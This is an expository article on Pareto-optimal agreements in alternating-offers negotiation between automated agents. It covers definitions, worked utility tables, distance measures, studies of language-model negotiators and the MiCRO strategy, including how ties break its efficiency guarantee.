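# Pareto-optimal agreements in alternating-offers negotiation between automated agents, and two-phase protocols meant to guarantee them

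## Alternating offers and Pareto-optimal agreements

Automated negotiation is bargaining between computer programs, called agents, that each act for a different person or organisation. *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents* (Baarslag, 2016) traces interest in these agents to the beginning of the 1980s and to early systems such as the Contract Net Protocol, which computers on a network use to share out tasks. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) reports growing use of automated negotiation in electronic commerce and in distributing power over smart grids.

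In most of this work, two agents take turns making offers. One proposes a complete deal, and the other accepts it, proposes a different one or leaves. The agents sometimes settle on a deal even though another available deal would have been better for one of them and no worse for the other. Economists call such a deal inefficient, or not Pareto-optimal. In *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012) attribute inefficient deals to the agents not knowing each other's preferences. They designed a protocol in which the agents reach an initial agreement and then search for a better one.

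### Issues, outcomes and preferences

A negotiation concerns one or more issues, each with a set of possible values. An outcome is a possible deal that assigns one value to every issue. For m issues, it has the form ω = (ω₁, …, ωₘ), and Ω is the set of all outcomes. Suppose a firm buying laptops still has to settle only the delivery time, which can be one week or six, and the warranty, which can last one year or three. Ω then has four outcomes. The number of outcomes is the product of the numbers of values for each issue, so it grows quickly as issues are added. Ten issues with five values each give 9,765,625 outcomes.

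Each agent has preferences over Ω. The usual way to write them down is a utility function u, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Many studies assume that the number is a weighted sum over the issues:

u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + … + wₘeₘ(ωₘ)

Here eⱼ scores the value of issue j between 0 and 1, and the weights wⱼ, which add up to 1, express how much each issue matters. Suppose the laptop buyer wants quick delivery and a long warranty, and puts weight 0.8 on delivery and 0.2 on the warranty. One-week delivery with a one-year warranty is then worth 0.8 to the buyer. The seller wants the opposite on both issues but puts weight 0.2 on delivery and 0.8 on the warranty, so the same deal is also worth 0.8 to the seller.

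The weighted sum is easy to compute, but it cannot express preferences in which one issue depends on another. Li and colleagues give the example of a research group that orders computers and prefers Windows XP to Linux if the machines have an Intel processor. The group cannot score the operating system separately from the processor.

An agent can also rank the outcomes without assigning them numbers. Every utility function yields a ranking, but a ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than the next. Some agents cannot rank all the outcomes. Li and colleagues allow for pairs of outcomes that an agent finds incomparable, which differs from indifference because an indifferent agent has compared the two and found them equally good.

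In the standard setting, both agents know Ω, but each agent's preferences are private. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2014) state both assumptions in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*. For example, the laptop buyer knows that a six-week delivery is possible but does not know how much the seller would like it.

An agent's reservation value is what it gets if there is no agreement, such as the worth of the best deal available elsewhere or of keeping its money. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models as negotiators, writes this value as bᵢ for agent i and gives the rule that the agent should not accept an outcome ω if uᵢ(ω) < bᵢ. An outcome is *individually rational* if uᵢ(ω) ≥ bᵢ for every agent i, so that no agent would have done better by walking away. *PieArena* notes that an agent may still walk away when the deal and the alternative are worth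 the same, because of risk, effort or reputation. An agent that only ranks outcomes has, instead of a reservation value, a point in its ranking below which it prefers no deal.

Most negotiations have a deadline, set in rounds or minutes, and agents that haven't agreed by then get only their reservation values. The deadline was three minutes in the 2015 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament, according to *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017). Some models also reduce a deal's value over time by multiplying each utility by δᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and δ is between 0 and 1. A small δ means high time pressure.

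### The alternating-offers protocol

A protocol is the set of rules under which agents reach an agreement, and a strategy is an agent's way of choosing its moves within those rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces and the strategy to a player's way of deciding on the next move. Whoever runs a marketplace can impose a protocol on everyone who trades there, but each agent's designer chooses its strategy, and the designers have different interests. A protocol's guarantee about agreements may therefore hold whatever strategies the agents use, or it may hold only for particular strategies and no longer apply if one designer chooses a different one.

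The alternating-offers protocol for two agents works like this:

1. One agent opens by proposing an outcome. It may also leave at once, but it cannot accept, since there is no proposal yet.
2. The other agent replies. If it accepts, the negotiation ends and the proposed outcome is the agreement. If it leaves, the negotiation ends without one. If it proposes another outcome, it thereby rejects the proposal before it.
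3. After such a counter-offer the turn goes back to the agent that opened, which now has the same choice between accepting, leaving and proposing.
4. The agents go on in this way until one of them accepts, one of them leaves or the deadline passes.

An agent can accept only the latest proposal, so an earlier one must be proposed again before it can be accepted. The agents exchange nothing besides these moves, so they give no reasons and disclose no rankings or weights.

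In the laptop case, the buyer might open with its favourite outcome, one-week delivery and a three-year warranty. The seller answers with its own favourite, six-week delivery and a one-year warranty. The buyer then proposes one-week delivery and a one-year warranty, and the seller accepts. The deal is worth 0.8 to each agent, and neither has learned the other's weights. The rules do not restrict which outcomes an agent may propose or accept, so other strategies could have produced a different deal or none.

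The Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol is the usual extension to more than two agents. The agents take turns, and a proposal becomes the agreement once all the others have accepted it one after another. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes alternating offers as the standard for two agents and the stacked version as the most widely adopted protocol for larger groups. Researchers also use the two-agent rules when one party is human, as in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026).

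### Pareto improvements and Pareto-optimal outcomes

Take two outcomes ω and ω′. Moving from ω to ω′ is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off:

uᵢ(ω′) ≥ uᵢ(ω) for every agent i, and uᵢ(ω′) > uᵢ(ω) for at least one agent i.

An outcome ω is *dominated* if Ω contains such an ω′, and *Pareto-optimal* otherwise. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes.

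A weaker notion of Pareto optimality matters for two-phase protocols. An outcome ω is *weakly Pareto-optimal* if no ω′ in Ω is strictly better for every agent, meaning that uᵢ(ω′) > uᵢ(ω) for all i. Every Pareto-optimal outcome is also weakly Pareto-optimal, but the converse is false. An example with six outcomes shows this for a buyer and a seller who both have a reservation value of 0.

| Outcome | Utility to the buyer | Utility to the seller | Pareto improvements on it |
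|---|---|---|---|
| p | 100 | 10 | none |
| q | 80 | 60 | none |
| r | 60 | 60 | q |
| s | 55 | 45 | q, r |
| t | 30 | 90 | none |
| u | 10 | 100 | none |

Outcomes p, q, t and u are all Pareto-optimal. Outcome p is the buyer's single favourite, so any other outcome is worse for the buyer, and the same is true of u for the seller. From q, only a move to p would leave the buyer at least as well off, but it would cut the seller's utility from 60 to 10. From t, only a move to u would leave the seller at least as well off, but it would cut the buyer's utility from 30 to 10.

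Outcome r is dominated, because q gives the buyer 20 more and the seller the same. But r is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because no outcome in the table gives both agents more than 60 each. Outcome s is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, since q and r are both better than s for both agents.

The two notions differ only because of ties. The seller is indifferent between q and r. If the seller's utility for r were 59 instead of 60, q would be strictly better for both agents, and r would no longer be even weakly Pareto-optimal. The two notions coincide when each agent can compare every pair of outcomes and is not indifferent between any two.

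These definitions require only the agents' rankings, not utilities. Here, the buyer ranks the outcomes p, q, r, s, t, u, and the seller ranks them u, t, then q and r tied, then s, then p. For agents that cannot compare some pairs of outcomes, Li and colleagues use a stricter definition. An outcome is Pareto-optimal only if there is no other outcome that at least one agent strictly prefers and every agent finds either at least as good or incomparable. An agent that cannot compare two outcomes is thus treated as having no objection to switching between them. For agents that can compare all outcomes, the stricter definition is the same as the ordinary one.

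Individual rationality is a separate test from Pareto optimality. If the buyer could get 40 elsewhere, t and u would still be Pareto-optimal, but a sensible buyer would refuse both. The dominated outcomes r and s would still be worth accepting. Breaking off negotiations can also be wasteful, because with reservation values of 0, both agents do better under any of the six outcomes than with no deal.

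### Fairness, totals and the choice of outcomes

Pareto-optimality does not depend on whether the division is even. Outcome p is Pareto-optimal although the seller's utility is a tenth of the buyer's. Outcome r is the only one in the table with equal utilities, and it is dominated.

Researchers use separate measures for fairness, which Vente and colleagues list under their own heading. The best known is the Nash solution, the outcome with the largest product of the agents' utilities, each measured from that agent's reservation value. In the table, this is q, with a product of 80 × 60 = 4,800, compared with 3,600 for r, 2,700 for t, and 1,000 each for p and u.

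A Pareto-optimal outcome need not have the highest total utility. The totals are 110 for p, 140 for q, 120 for r, 100 for s, 120 for t and 110 for u. Both p and u are Pareto-optimal, but they have lower totals than r, which is dominated. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an outcome with the highest total globally optimal. Such an outcome must be Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement on it would have a higher total. They nevertheless treat Pareto-optimality as the main test of efficiency and the total as a secondary one, reasoning that self-interested agents will not in general give up utility to raise the total.

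Reaching the Pareto frontier is therefore different from making a Pareto improvement. Moving from r to p reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome but leaves the seller 50 worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Moving from s to r is a Pareto improvement, but r is still dominated. If two agents held r as an initial agreement, both would consent to q, but the seller would have good reason to veto p.

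Whether an agreement is Pareto-optimal also depends on which outcomes are available. Removing q from the table makes r Pareto-optimal without changing r's utilities. If the seller finds that it can also install the software, and this adds an outcome worth (85, 65), then q is dominated. A claim that an agreement is Pareto-optimal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the outcome set Ω. A protocol that confines the agents to part of Ω can at best guarantee optimality within that part.

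Delay can also change which agreement is better. Suppose that δ = 0.5 for both agents and that they reach q halfway to the deadline. The factor is then 0.5 to the power 0.5, about 0.71, so q is worth roughly 57 to the buyer and 42 to the seller. If they had agreed on r at the start, each would have had 60. Whether a long search for a better outcome is worthwhile therefore depends on how much value is lost to the delay.

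### Why a fixed sum poses no problem

Much of the theory of alternating-offers bargaining began with a case in which inefficient deals cannot occur. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. If player 1 gets x, player 2 gets 1 − x, so any change that gives one player more gives the other exactly that much less. As long as each player simply wants more pie, every division is therefore Pareto-optimal.

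When two players bargain over how to split a whole pie, any division they agree on is Pareto-optimal, even one that gives everything to one player. Rubinstein proved that if each player pays a fixed cost for every round of bargaining, and player 1's cost is lower, then the only equilibrium division gives player 1 the whole pie. Equilibrium here means that neither player could gain by switching strategy at any point in the game. The players can still lose value through delay, or lose the entire pie if they never agree.

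Laptops are different. The buyer and the seller disagree about each issue taken alone, just as they would about a pie, and yet their four possible deals are not all equally efficient:

| Delivery and warranty | Utility to the buyer | Utility to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| one week, three years | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| one week, one year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| six weeks, three years | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| six weeks, one year | 0.0 | 1.0 |

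In the deal with six weeks and three years, each side has won the issue it cares less about. If they swap, the buyer gives up a warranty worth 0.2 to it and gains a delivery date worth 0.8, and the seller likewise gives up 0.2 to gain 0.8. Both gain because they weight the issues differently. If each side weighted the two issues equally, both middle deals would be worth 0.5 to each side, and swapping would help neither.

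Even a negotiation over a single issue can end in a dominated outcome. Two people choosing a day for a meeting, for example, may settle on one that both dislike. Dominated outcomes are possible when the agents do not rank all outcomes in exactly opposite orders. Agents usually have opposite rankings on a single issue like price, but not when there are several issues of unequal importance. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that players can move away from a dominated offer without either of them conceding anything.

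### Distance from the Pareto frontier

Whether an agreement is Pareto-optimal is a yes-or-no matter, and researchers who compare strategies over hundreds of negotiations want a number. The common choice is the distance from the agreement to the frontier. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) defines it as the straight-line distance, in utilities, to the nearest Pareto-optimal outcome:

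d(ω) = the smallest value of √[(u₁(ω) − u₁(ω\*))² + (u₂(ω) − u₂(ω\*))²] over all Pareto-optimal ω\*.

The distance is 0 for p, q, t and u. The nearest Pareto-optimal outcome to both r and s is q, at a distance of 20 for r and √(25² + 15²), or about 29, for s. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages the distance over all outcomes in Ω. For the table, this average is about 8. It describes the negotiation problem rather than any agreement, so the higher it is, the further a random outcome tends to lie from the frontier.

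An outcome's distance from the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. Vente and colleagues describe it as the line that joins the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Outcome r is about 10 from the line between q and t, instead of 20, but the nearest point on that line is not a deal the two agents could make.

The distance also depends on the units of utility. Halving all the buyer's utilities changes none of its choices but cuts the distance between r and q from 20 to 10. Studies therefore tend to put every agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure can't be used for agents that only rank outcomes.

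The distance is also not the same as the gain the agents have missed. An outcome worth (78, 20) would lie about 24 from p and about 40 from q, so its score would be 24. But p is worse for the seller than this outcome, and only q is a Pareto improvement.

A tournament's average Pareto distance can also mix inefficient agreements with failures to agree, and a study of inefficient agreements should report the two separately. For a two-agent tournament on the ANAC model, *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* reports an average Pareto distance of 0.507 for an agent named HardlinerParty and 0.047 for one named ConcederParty. HardlinerParty reached agreement in 49.6% of its sessions and had an average utility of 0.496, so it got practically its maximum utility of 1 whenever it agreed. An outcome at one agent's maximum is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, so nearly all of the 0.507 must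 come from the failed sessions, which presumably entered the average as zero utility for both sides.

A low Pareto distance also does not mean that an agent got a good deal. In the same tournament, RandomCounterOfferParty had a Pareto distance of 0.045, slightly lower than the conceder's, but its average utility was 0.440 while its opponents' was 0.957. Its distance from the Nash solution, 0.415, reflects this imbalance. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* uses distance from the Nash solution to judge agreements between people and machines. This measure penalises unequal deals on the Pareto frontier as well as dominated ones.

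Computing any of these distances requires both agents' preferences and a search through Ω. Vente and colleagues note that the computation needed to find the frontier grows steeply with the number of issues, and that researchers often approximate the frontier with genetic algorithms, which combine good candidates to produce better ones. An experimenter who wrote both utility functions can at least attempt the calculation, but a negotiating agent knows only its own, so it usually cannot tell whether an offer is dominated unless that offer is its single favourite outcome.

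## Why the first offer both agents accept can be inefficient

In the earlier example with six possible outcomes, p to u, suppose the buyer accepts any outcome worth at least 50 to it and the seller accepts any worth at least 40. Both would then accept three of the outcomes: q, worth 80 to the buyer and 60 to the seller; r, worth 60 to each; and s, worth 55 to the buyer and 45 to the seller. If one agent proposes s first, the other accepts and the negotiation ends, even though q would have given the buyer 25 more points and the seller 15 more.

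Both agents can follow their acceptance rules and still reach an inefficient agreement, because the rules compare the latest offer with a threshold, not with the outcomes that nobody has proposed. Some agents use the counter-offer they were about to make as the threshold, but that is only one outcome among many.

A buyer that worked strictly down its own ranking would propose p, then q, which the seller would accept, so it would never propose s. But many agents set a target utility for each turn and propose an outcome close to it. If the buyer's target drops from 100 to 55 in one step, the buyer skips q and r and proposes s. In a large negotiation, there may be thousands of outcomes near any target, all about equally good for the proposer but very different in value to the other agent.

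### Private and withheld preferences

Each agent can evaluate a possible improvement only for itself. The buyer can calculate that q is worth 25 more to it than s, but not whether the seller would gain or lose by switching from s to q.

*Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations Based on Multi-criteria Decision* (Vo and Padgham, 2007) gives an example in money. Agent A needs a task done that is worth $150 to it, and agent B can do it at a cost of $100. A also owns a resource, of which B wants between 10 and 20 units. Each unit is worth $10 to B and costs A $7 to supply, so every unit traded creates $3 of value. In an efficient deal, B does the task and receives 20 units, whatever the payment between them. Suppose they agree on 10 units instead. Ten more would cost A $70 and be worth $100 to B, so if B paid $85 for them, each agent would gain $15. To find that trade, the agents need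 to know something about both A's cost per unit and the value of a unit to B.

They have good reason to keep those figures private, because they are also haggling over the payment. If A learns that a unit is worth $10 to B, it can hold out for nearly $10. Vo and Padgham point out that few people shopping for a notebook computer would start by telling the dealer how much they want an extended warranty and how much they would pay for it. A negotiator may also present a trivial concession as a major one and refuse to concede anything else, or misreport its preferences in other ways to gain an advantage. The conflict theorists Lax and Sebenius call this tension between creating value and claiming it the Negotiator's Dilemma. Vo and Padgham expect it to end in an inefficient compromise or deadlock.

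Even agents that know the other side's preferences may not reach an efficient agreement. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), some language-model agents had their partner's preference list from the first turn, and well before the end they had formed accurate beliefs about what the partner valued. The final price still depended strongly on the first price named by either agent, and only weakly on how much the agents cared about price. The agents adjusted that first price bit by bit instead of looking for trades between issues. An agent must also use its knowledge to choose better offers, and a strategy that only checks whether the latest offer is good enough has no step for this.

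### Deadlines and falling thresholds

Many strategies lower their demands as the deadline approaches. Each reduction can add to the outcomes that both agents would accept, and some of the additions may be dominated:

| Buyer's threshold | Seller's threshold | Outcomes both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | none |
| 70 | 50 | q |
| 60 | 50 | q, r |
| 50 | 40 | q, r, s |

With thresholds of 70 and 50, the agents can agree only on q. Once the thresholds fall to 50 and 40, both agents would also accept either of two dominated outcomes. If they kept their initial thresholds of 90 and 70, they would avoid accepting a dominated outcome, but they would never reach an agreement.

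A strategy therefore has two parts, which *Efficient Methods for Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Somefun, Gerding and La Poutré, 2006) treats separately. At each turn, a concession strategy sets how much utility the agent asks for, and a search method picks one of the many offers that would give it that much. The paper's agents negotiate a subscription with a fixed fee and a price per unit. Suppose the customer expects to read 100 articles and the seller expects the customer to read 80. If they cut the price per article by $1 and raise the fee by $90, each expects to be $10 better off. The search method has to find such changes using only the sequence of offers.

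Somefun and colleagues warn that a slow search may achieve very little before the agents' concessions lead to a deal. The concessions also shift the efficient deal that the search is approaching. In their experiments, one agent chose, from the offers at its desired utility, the one closest to the other's last offer, and the other agent used an accelerated version of the same method. The agreements were very close to Pareto-optimal under a variety of concession strategies. Falling thresholds therefore do the most harm when the agents concede faster than they search.

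### Offers that explore too little

An agent could learn about the other's preferences by trying out different offers, but any offer may become the agreement. Suppose the buyer proposes t, which is worth 30 to the buyer and 90 to the seller, to find out how the seller feels about it. If the seller accepts, the buyer is left with a bad deal. A careful buyer therefore proposes only outcomes it would be content to get. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, argues that this risk may keep agents from exploring enough of the possible outcomes. One remedy is to let an agent withdraw its offer at the last moment, after the other has accepted it. Mohammad thinks this reduces the problem but knows of no rigorous way to show that the problem goes away.

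Agents also use many turns to repeat their own earlier offers. Mohammad cites evaluations in which more than 75% of offers were repeats. At that rate, 100 offers cover fewer than 25 of what may be millions of outcomes. Agents have an incentive to repeat offers, since one that doesn't concede as time passes will probably get more concessions from its partner. The 75% figure comes from a short paper that argues for new protocols, and it may not hold for every group of agents. Some repeats are also useful, because an agent that has lowered its threshold since rejecting an offer can accept it only if it receives it again.

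Language-model agents can also get stuck on an old division. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studies games in which pairs of agents divide resources over several rounds. When the scenario stayed the same, the agents repeated their exact joint allocation in 46.5% of rounds. After a round in which they had overdrawn the resources, they did so only 0.6% of the time. So they corrected plain errors but often kept a workable allocation. When one agent told the other how much to take, it typically did so in the opening message, before they had exchanged any information. Deferring to that first proposal led to a suboptimal outcome more often than not.

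### Settling issues one at a time

Suppose the laptop buyer and seller settle delivery first, and the seller gets its six weeks. Then the buyer gets its three-year warranty because the seller won the first issue. That is the deal worth only 0.2 to each of them, and the seller can no longer trade delivery for the warranty because delivery is already settled.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, compare three procedures for negotiating several issues. In a package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the other agent accepts or rejects it as a whole. In the simultaneous procedure, the agents split the issues into groups and negotiate each group separately but at the same time. In the sequential procedure, they negotiate the groups one after another.

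The comparison rests on strong assumptions. Each issue is a pie of size 1 that the agents can divide in any proportion, and it shrinks each period by a discount factor. An agent's utility is a weighted sum of its shares, and both agents get nothing if the earlier of their deadlines passes without a deal. In the basic model, both agents know all the weights, discount factors and deadlines, and they play equilibrium strategies.

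One example has three pies, two periods and a discount factor of 0.5. Agent a makes the first offer and weights the pies 1, 2 and 3, while agent b weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If b rejects the first offer, it makes the last one and can claim everything, but by then the pies have shrunk to half their size. So a has to offer b exactly half of what the pies under discussion are worth to b.

In the simultaneous procedure, pies 1 and 2 form one group and pie 3 the other:

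- In the first group, b must get 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. The cheapest way for a to provide this is to give up three quarters of pie 1, because any part of pie 2 is worth four times as much to a as to b.
- In the second group, b must get 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which takes half of pie 3.
- Over both groups, a gets 0.25 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.75 and b gets 0.875.

In a package deal, b must also get 0.875, but a can now provide all of it from pie 1 by giving up seven eighths of that pie. Agent a keeps all of pies 2 and 3 and gets 0.125 + 2 + 3 = 5.125. The package is a Pareto improvement on the two separate deals because a gains 1.375 and b loses nothing. Under the separate deals, b held half of pie 3, which was worth 0.125 to b and 1.5 to a.

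Fatima and colleagues prove that in this model the package deal always gives a Pareto-optimal outcome. The other two procedures sometimes don't, and in the sequential one the later pies also shrink while the agents negotiate the earlier ones. Outside such models, negotiators may have little choice about the procedure. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with frontline negotiators and describes many agreements as a series of small binding deals, each limiting the next.

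The proof also needs a to know b's weights, because a compares them with its own to decide which pie to give up, and it can't do that when preferences are private. Fatima and colleagues introduce uncertainty only about deadlines, but even this can leave both agents with nothing. In another of their examples, an agent that must finish in the first period claims all of both pies, because there is a 90% chance that the other agent must finish then too. This gives it an expected utility of 2.7, compared with 2.325 for an offer that the other agent would accept whichever deadline it has. If the other agent can wait, it refuses, and the negotiation ends without a deal.

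Package offers make trades across issues possible, then, but the agents still have to find them. The inefficient deal s was itself a package.

### How far agreements fall short

Studies of price alone cannot measure this kind of inefficiency, because every price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum is Pareto-optimal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the price of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Several models tended to settle at or near the seller's minimum, while people settled around the middle. These results show how the models divided the $10,000 gain.

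Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, built 40 negotiations with five issues and five values per issue. Each had 3,125 possible outcomes, few enough to compute the exact Pareto frontier. The two sides weighted two of the issues differently, so they could both gain by trading one for the other. They were directly opposed on a third issue, cared little about a fourth, and wanted the same value on the fifth. Language models from two families negotiated 160 times. They reached agreement in 96.2% of cases, after about six turns on average, but only one of the 154 agreements (0.7%) was Pareto-optimal. In 76.6% of the agreements, they missed the value both sides wanted on the fifth issue.

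The baseline in the same experiment is an outcome drawn at random from those both sides would accept. Such an outcome is Pareto-optimal 1.1% of the time, so the agents did no better than chance on this measure. They did slightly better on total utility, with deals that fell 20.5% short of the maximum, compared with 24.1% for random outcomes. Pareto optimality is a strict test, since one wrong value on a minor issue is enough to fail it. The shortfall in total utility suggests that the agents' losses were more than minor, although a Pareto-optimal outcome can also have a total below the maximum.

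Deception explains little of this loss. The shortfall was 19.5% when agents were told to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% when they were allowed to misrepresent them, a difference that could be due to chance. Ignorance of the partner's priorities may explain more, but the evidence for this is weak. Li, Chen and colleagues afterwards gave a language model one side's point table and the transcript, and asked it for the partner's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The shortfall was 20.0% in the negotiations where its answers were more accurate, only slightly smaller than the 21.3% in the rest.

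Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 160 tasks. The contracts combine a price with other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. Raising the price by a dollar costs the buyer exactly what the seller gains, so with one buyer and one seller a contract is Pareto-optimal only if it maximises their total utility. The agents could negotiate for 20 rounds but stopped after 3.2 to 6.6 on average, and their agreements missed 33% to 43% of the possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached or came very near the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of cases, more often than the other models. Many of the tasks involve several buyers or sellers, and their results are measured against the best possible pairing, so part of the shortfall may come from dealing with the wrong partner.

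Language models may stop negotiating early because they tend to take the first acceptable option. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents choose between proposals from competing businesses. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, and some took it every time. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in one scenario.

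*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses a simpler task in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. In the basic version, one agent gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the other gets the reverse. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, the total is 400 points. If they split both goods evenly, the total is 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two Llama models, with 30 runs per condition, reached agreements that averaged 75% to 76% of the maximum in free conversation and 76% to 84% with a fixed message format. These averages are consistent with a habit of splitting evenly but do not prove it, because the total is also 300 when one agent takes everything, and that outcome is Pareto-optimal.

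Some results are much better. In the contract negotiations of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), several outcomes lie on or close to the exact frontier when the environment has no random events. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment for *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, and report that agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. But these agents had little to discover, because both knew the profit formulas and the only private fact was whether the buyer faced high or low demand, whereas each agent in *Mind or Message?* saw only its own points.

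Stronger models also did better in Liang and Xu's experiments. The top models of three companies captured 98.9% of the possible profit, while the weakest tier captured 91.0%. The models named in these studies date from early 2026 or earlier, so later ones may come closer to the Pareto frontier.

### When delay costs more than the improvement

A quick agreement saves time and removes the risk that the other agent leaves or the deadline passes. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the top models took 3.25 rounds on average to reach their better contracts, and the weakest tier took 2.75. Each agent had a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. After discounting, the top models captured 65.3% of the possible profit and the weakest tier 65.4%, so the extra rounds cancelled out the gains from the better contracts.

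The same calculation works for the move from s to q. If the agents could have s now, or q after k more rounds with a discount factor δ per round, an agent gains by waiting only if

δᵏ × u(q) > u(s).

For the buyer, δᵏ must be greater than 55/80, or about 0.69. For the seller, who has less to gain in proportion, it must be greater than 45/60, or 0.75. With δ = 0.9, the values are:

| Deal | Utility to the buyer | Utility to the seller |
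|---|---|---|
| s now | 55 | 45 |
| q after 1 more round | 72 | 54 |
| q after 2 more rounds | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| q after 3 more rounds | 58.3 | 43.7 |
| q after 4 more rounds | 52.5 | 39.4 |

Both agents do better than with s if they find q within two more rounds. If it takes three, the buyer still gains but the seller does worse than with s, so the delayed q is no longer a Pareto improvement. If it takes four, both do worse. With δ = 0.7, the seller loses after even one more round, getting 42 instead of 45.

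Computer programs can exchange offers in seconds, so impatience is a poor explanation for a loss of 10% per round. Liang and Xu describe their discounted figures as a stress test and note that a discount factor can also represent the risk that talks break down. In that case, δ = 0.9 means a 10% chance of breakdown in each round.

Stopping early is harder to defend when delay reduces the agents' gains only slightly. The scoring rule in Liu and colleagues' benchmark deducts only 1% per round. Under that rule, an even split of 60% of the possible gain in round 5 scores about 47 out of 100, and an even split of the whole gain in round 15 scores about 87. An agent that could find the better contract in ten more rounds should therefore keep negotiating.

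An agent doesn't know whether it will find anything better than s, so its decision to search depends on whether s stays available. Suppose one more round of search finds q with probability f, and the delay reduces the value of any resulting agreement by 10%. If rejecting s means losing it, and a failed search leaves the agents with nothing, the seller should search only if 0.9 × 60f > 45, which requires f to be above 83%. The buyer needs f to be above 76%. If the agents can instead fall back on s when the search fails, the seller's condition becomes 0.9 × (60f + 45(1 − f)) > 45. The seller then gains from searching when f is above 33%, and the buyer when it is above about 24%.

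## When alternating offers reach a Pareto-optimal agreement in one phase

Any agreement between two agents is Pareto-optimal if each agent offers outcomes strictly from best to worst, accepts any offer at least as good as the one it would make next, and is never indifferent between two outcomes. This holds even if neither agent knows the other's preferences.

To see why, imagine that the buyer proposed ω and the seller accepted it, although both would have preferred ω′.

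1. The buyer offers better outcomes first, so it had proposed ω′ before ω. The seller rejected ω′, so at that point the seller's own next offer was something it liked more than ω′.
2. When the seller accepted ω, its next offer was no better for it than ω. It had therefore worked down its list past ω′ and had proposed ω′ itself.
3. By then the buyer had already proposed ω′, and its next offer was something worse. It would have accepted ω′, and the negotiation would have ended there.

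So the agents could not have later agreed on ω. The proof uses only the two rankings and works the same way if the seller proposed ω and the buyer accepted.

### The MiCRO strategy

Dave de Jonge turned this idea into a full strategy in 2022, called MiCRO ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers"). An agent using it needs to know the set of outcomes Ω, its own ranking of them, and the point below which it prefers no deal. It doesn't estimate what the other agent wants.

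*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* gives the rules. Before the negotiation, the agent sorts all outcomes from best to worst into a list ω₁, ω₂, and so on. During the negotiation, it counts how many different outcomes it has proposed (m) and how many the other agent has proposed (n).

- If m ≤ n, the agent is willing to propose the next outcome on its list, ωₘ₊₁.
- If m > n, it repeats one of its own earlier offers, chosen at random.
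- If ωₘ₊₁ is worth less than its reservation value, it also repeats an earlier offer, whatever the counts.
- It accepts an offer that is worth at least its reservation value and at least as much as the lowest outcome it is currently willing to propose. That outcome is ωₘ₊₁ if m ≤ n, and ωₘ if m > n.

The counts stop an agent from conceding alone. If the other agent only repeats itself, a MiCRO agent soon does the same.

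In the following run on the six outcomes p to u, the buyer makes the first offer and both agents have a reservation value of 0. The numbers in brackets are utilities to the agent whose turn it is.

| Turn | Agent | Offer it has received | Its own next offer | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer | none | p (100) | proposes p |
| 2 | seller | p (10) | u (100) | proposes u |
| 3 | buyer | u (10) | q (80) | proposes q |
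| 4 | seller | q (60) | t (90) | proposes t |
| 5 | buyer | t (30) | r (60) | proposes r |
| 6 | seller | r (60) | r or q (60) | accepts r |

The agents have agreed on r, although q is a Pareto improvement on it.

### How ties break the guarantee

The seller accepts r because it is worth 60, the same as the seller's next offer. It doesn't matter whether the seller ranks r or q third, since both are worth 60 to it.

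The agreement in this example is dominated only because the seller values q and r equally, at 60. If the seller's utility for q were 61, the first five offers would be the same, but q would be third on the seller's list. The seller would then reject r and propose q. The buyer would accept q, worth 80 to it, because its own next offer would be s, worth 55. If the seller's utility for q were 59, the run would end at r, as it does with the tie, but r would be Pareto-optimal because switching to q would hurt the seller.

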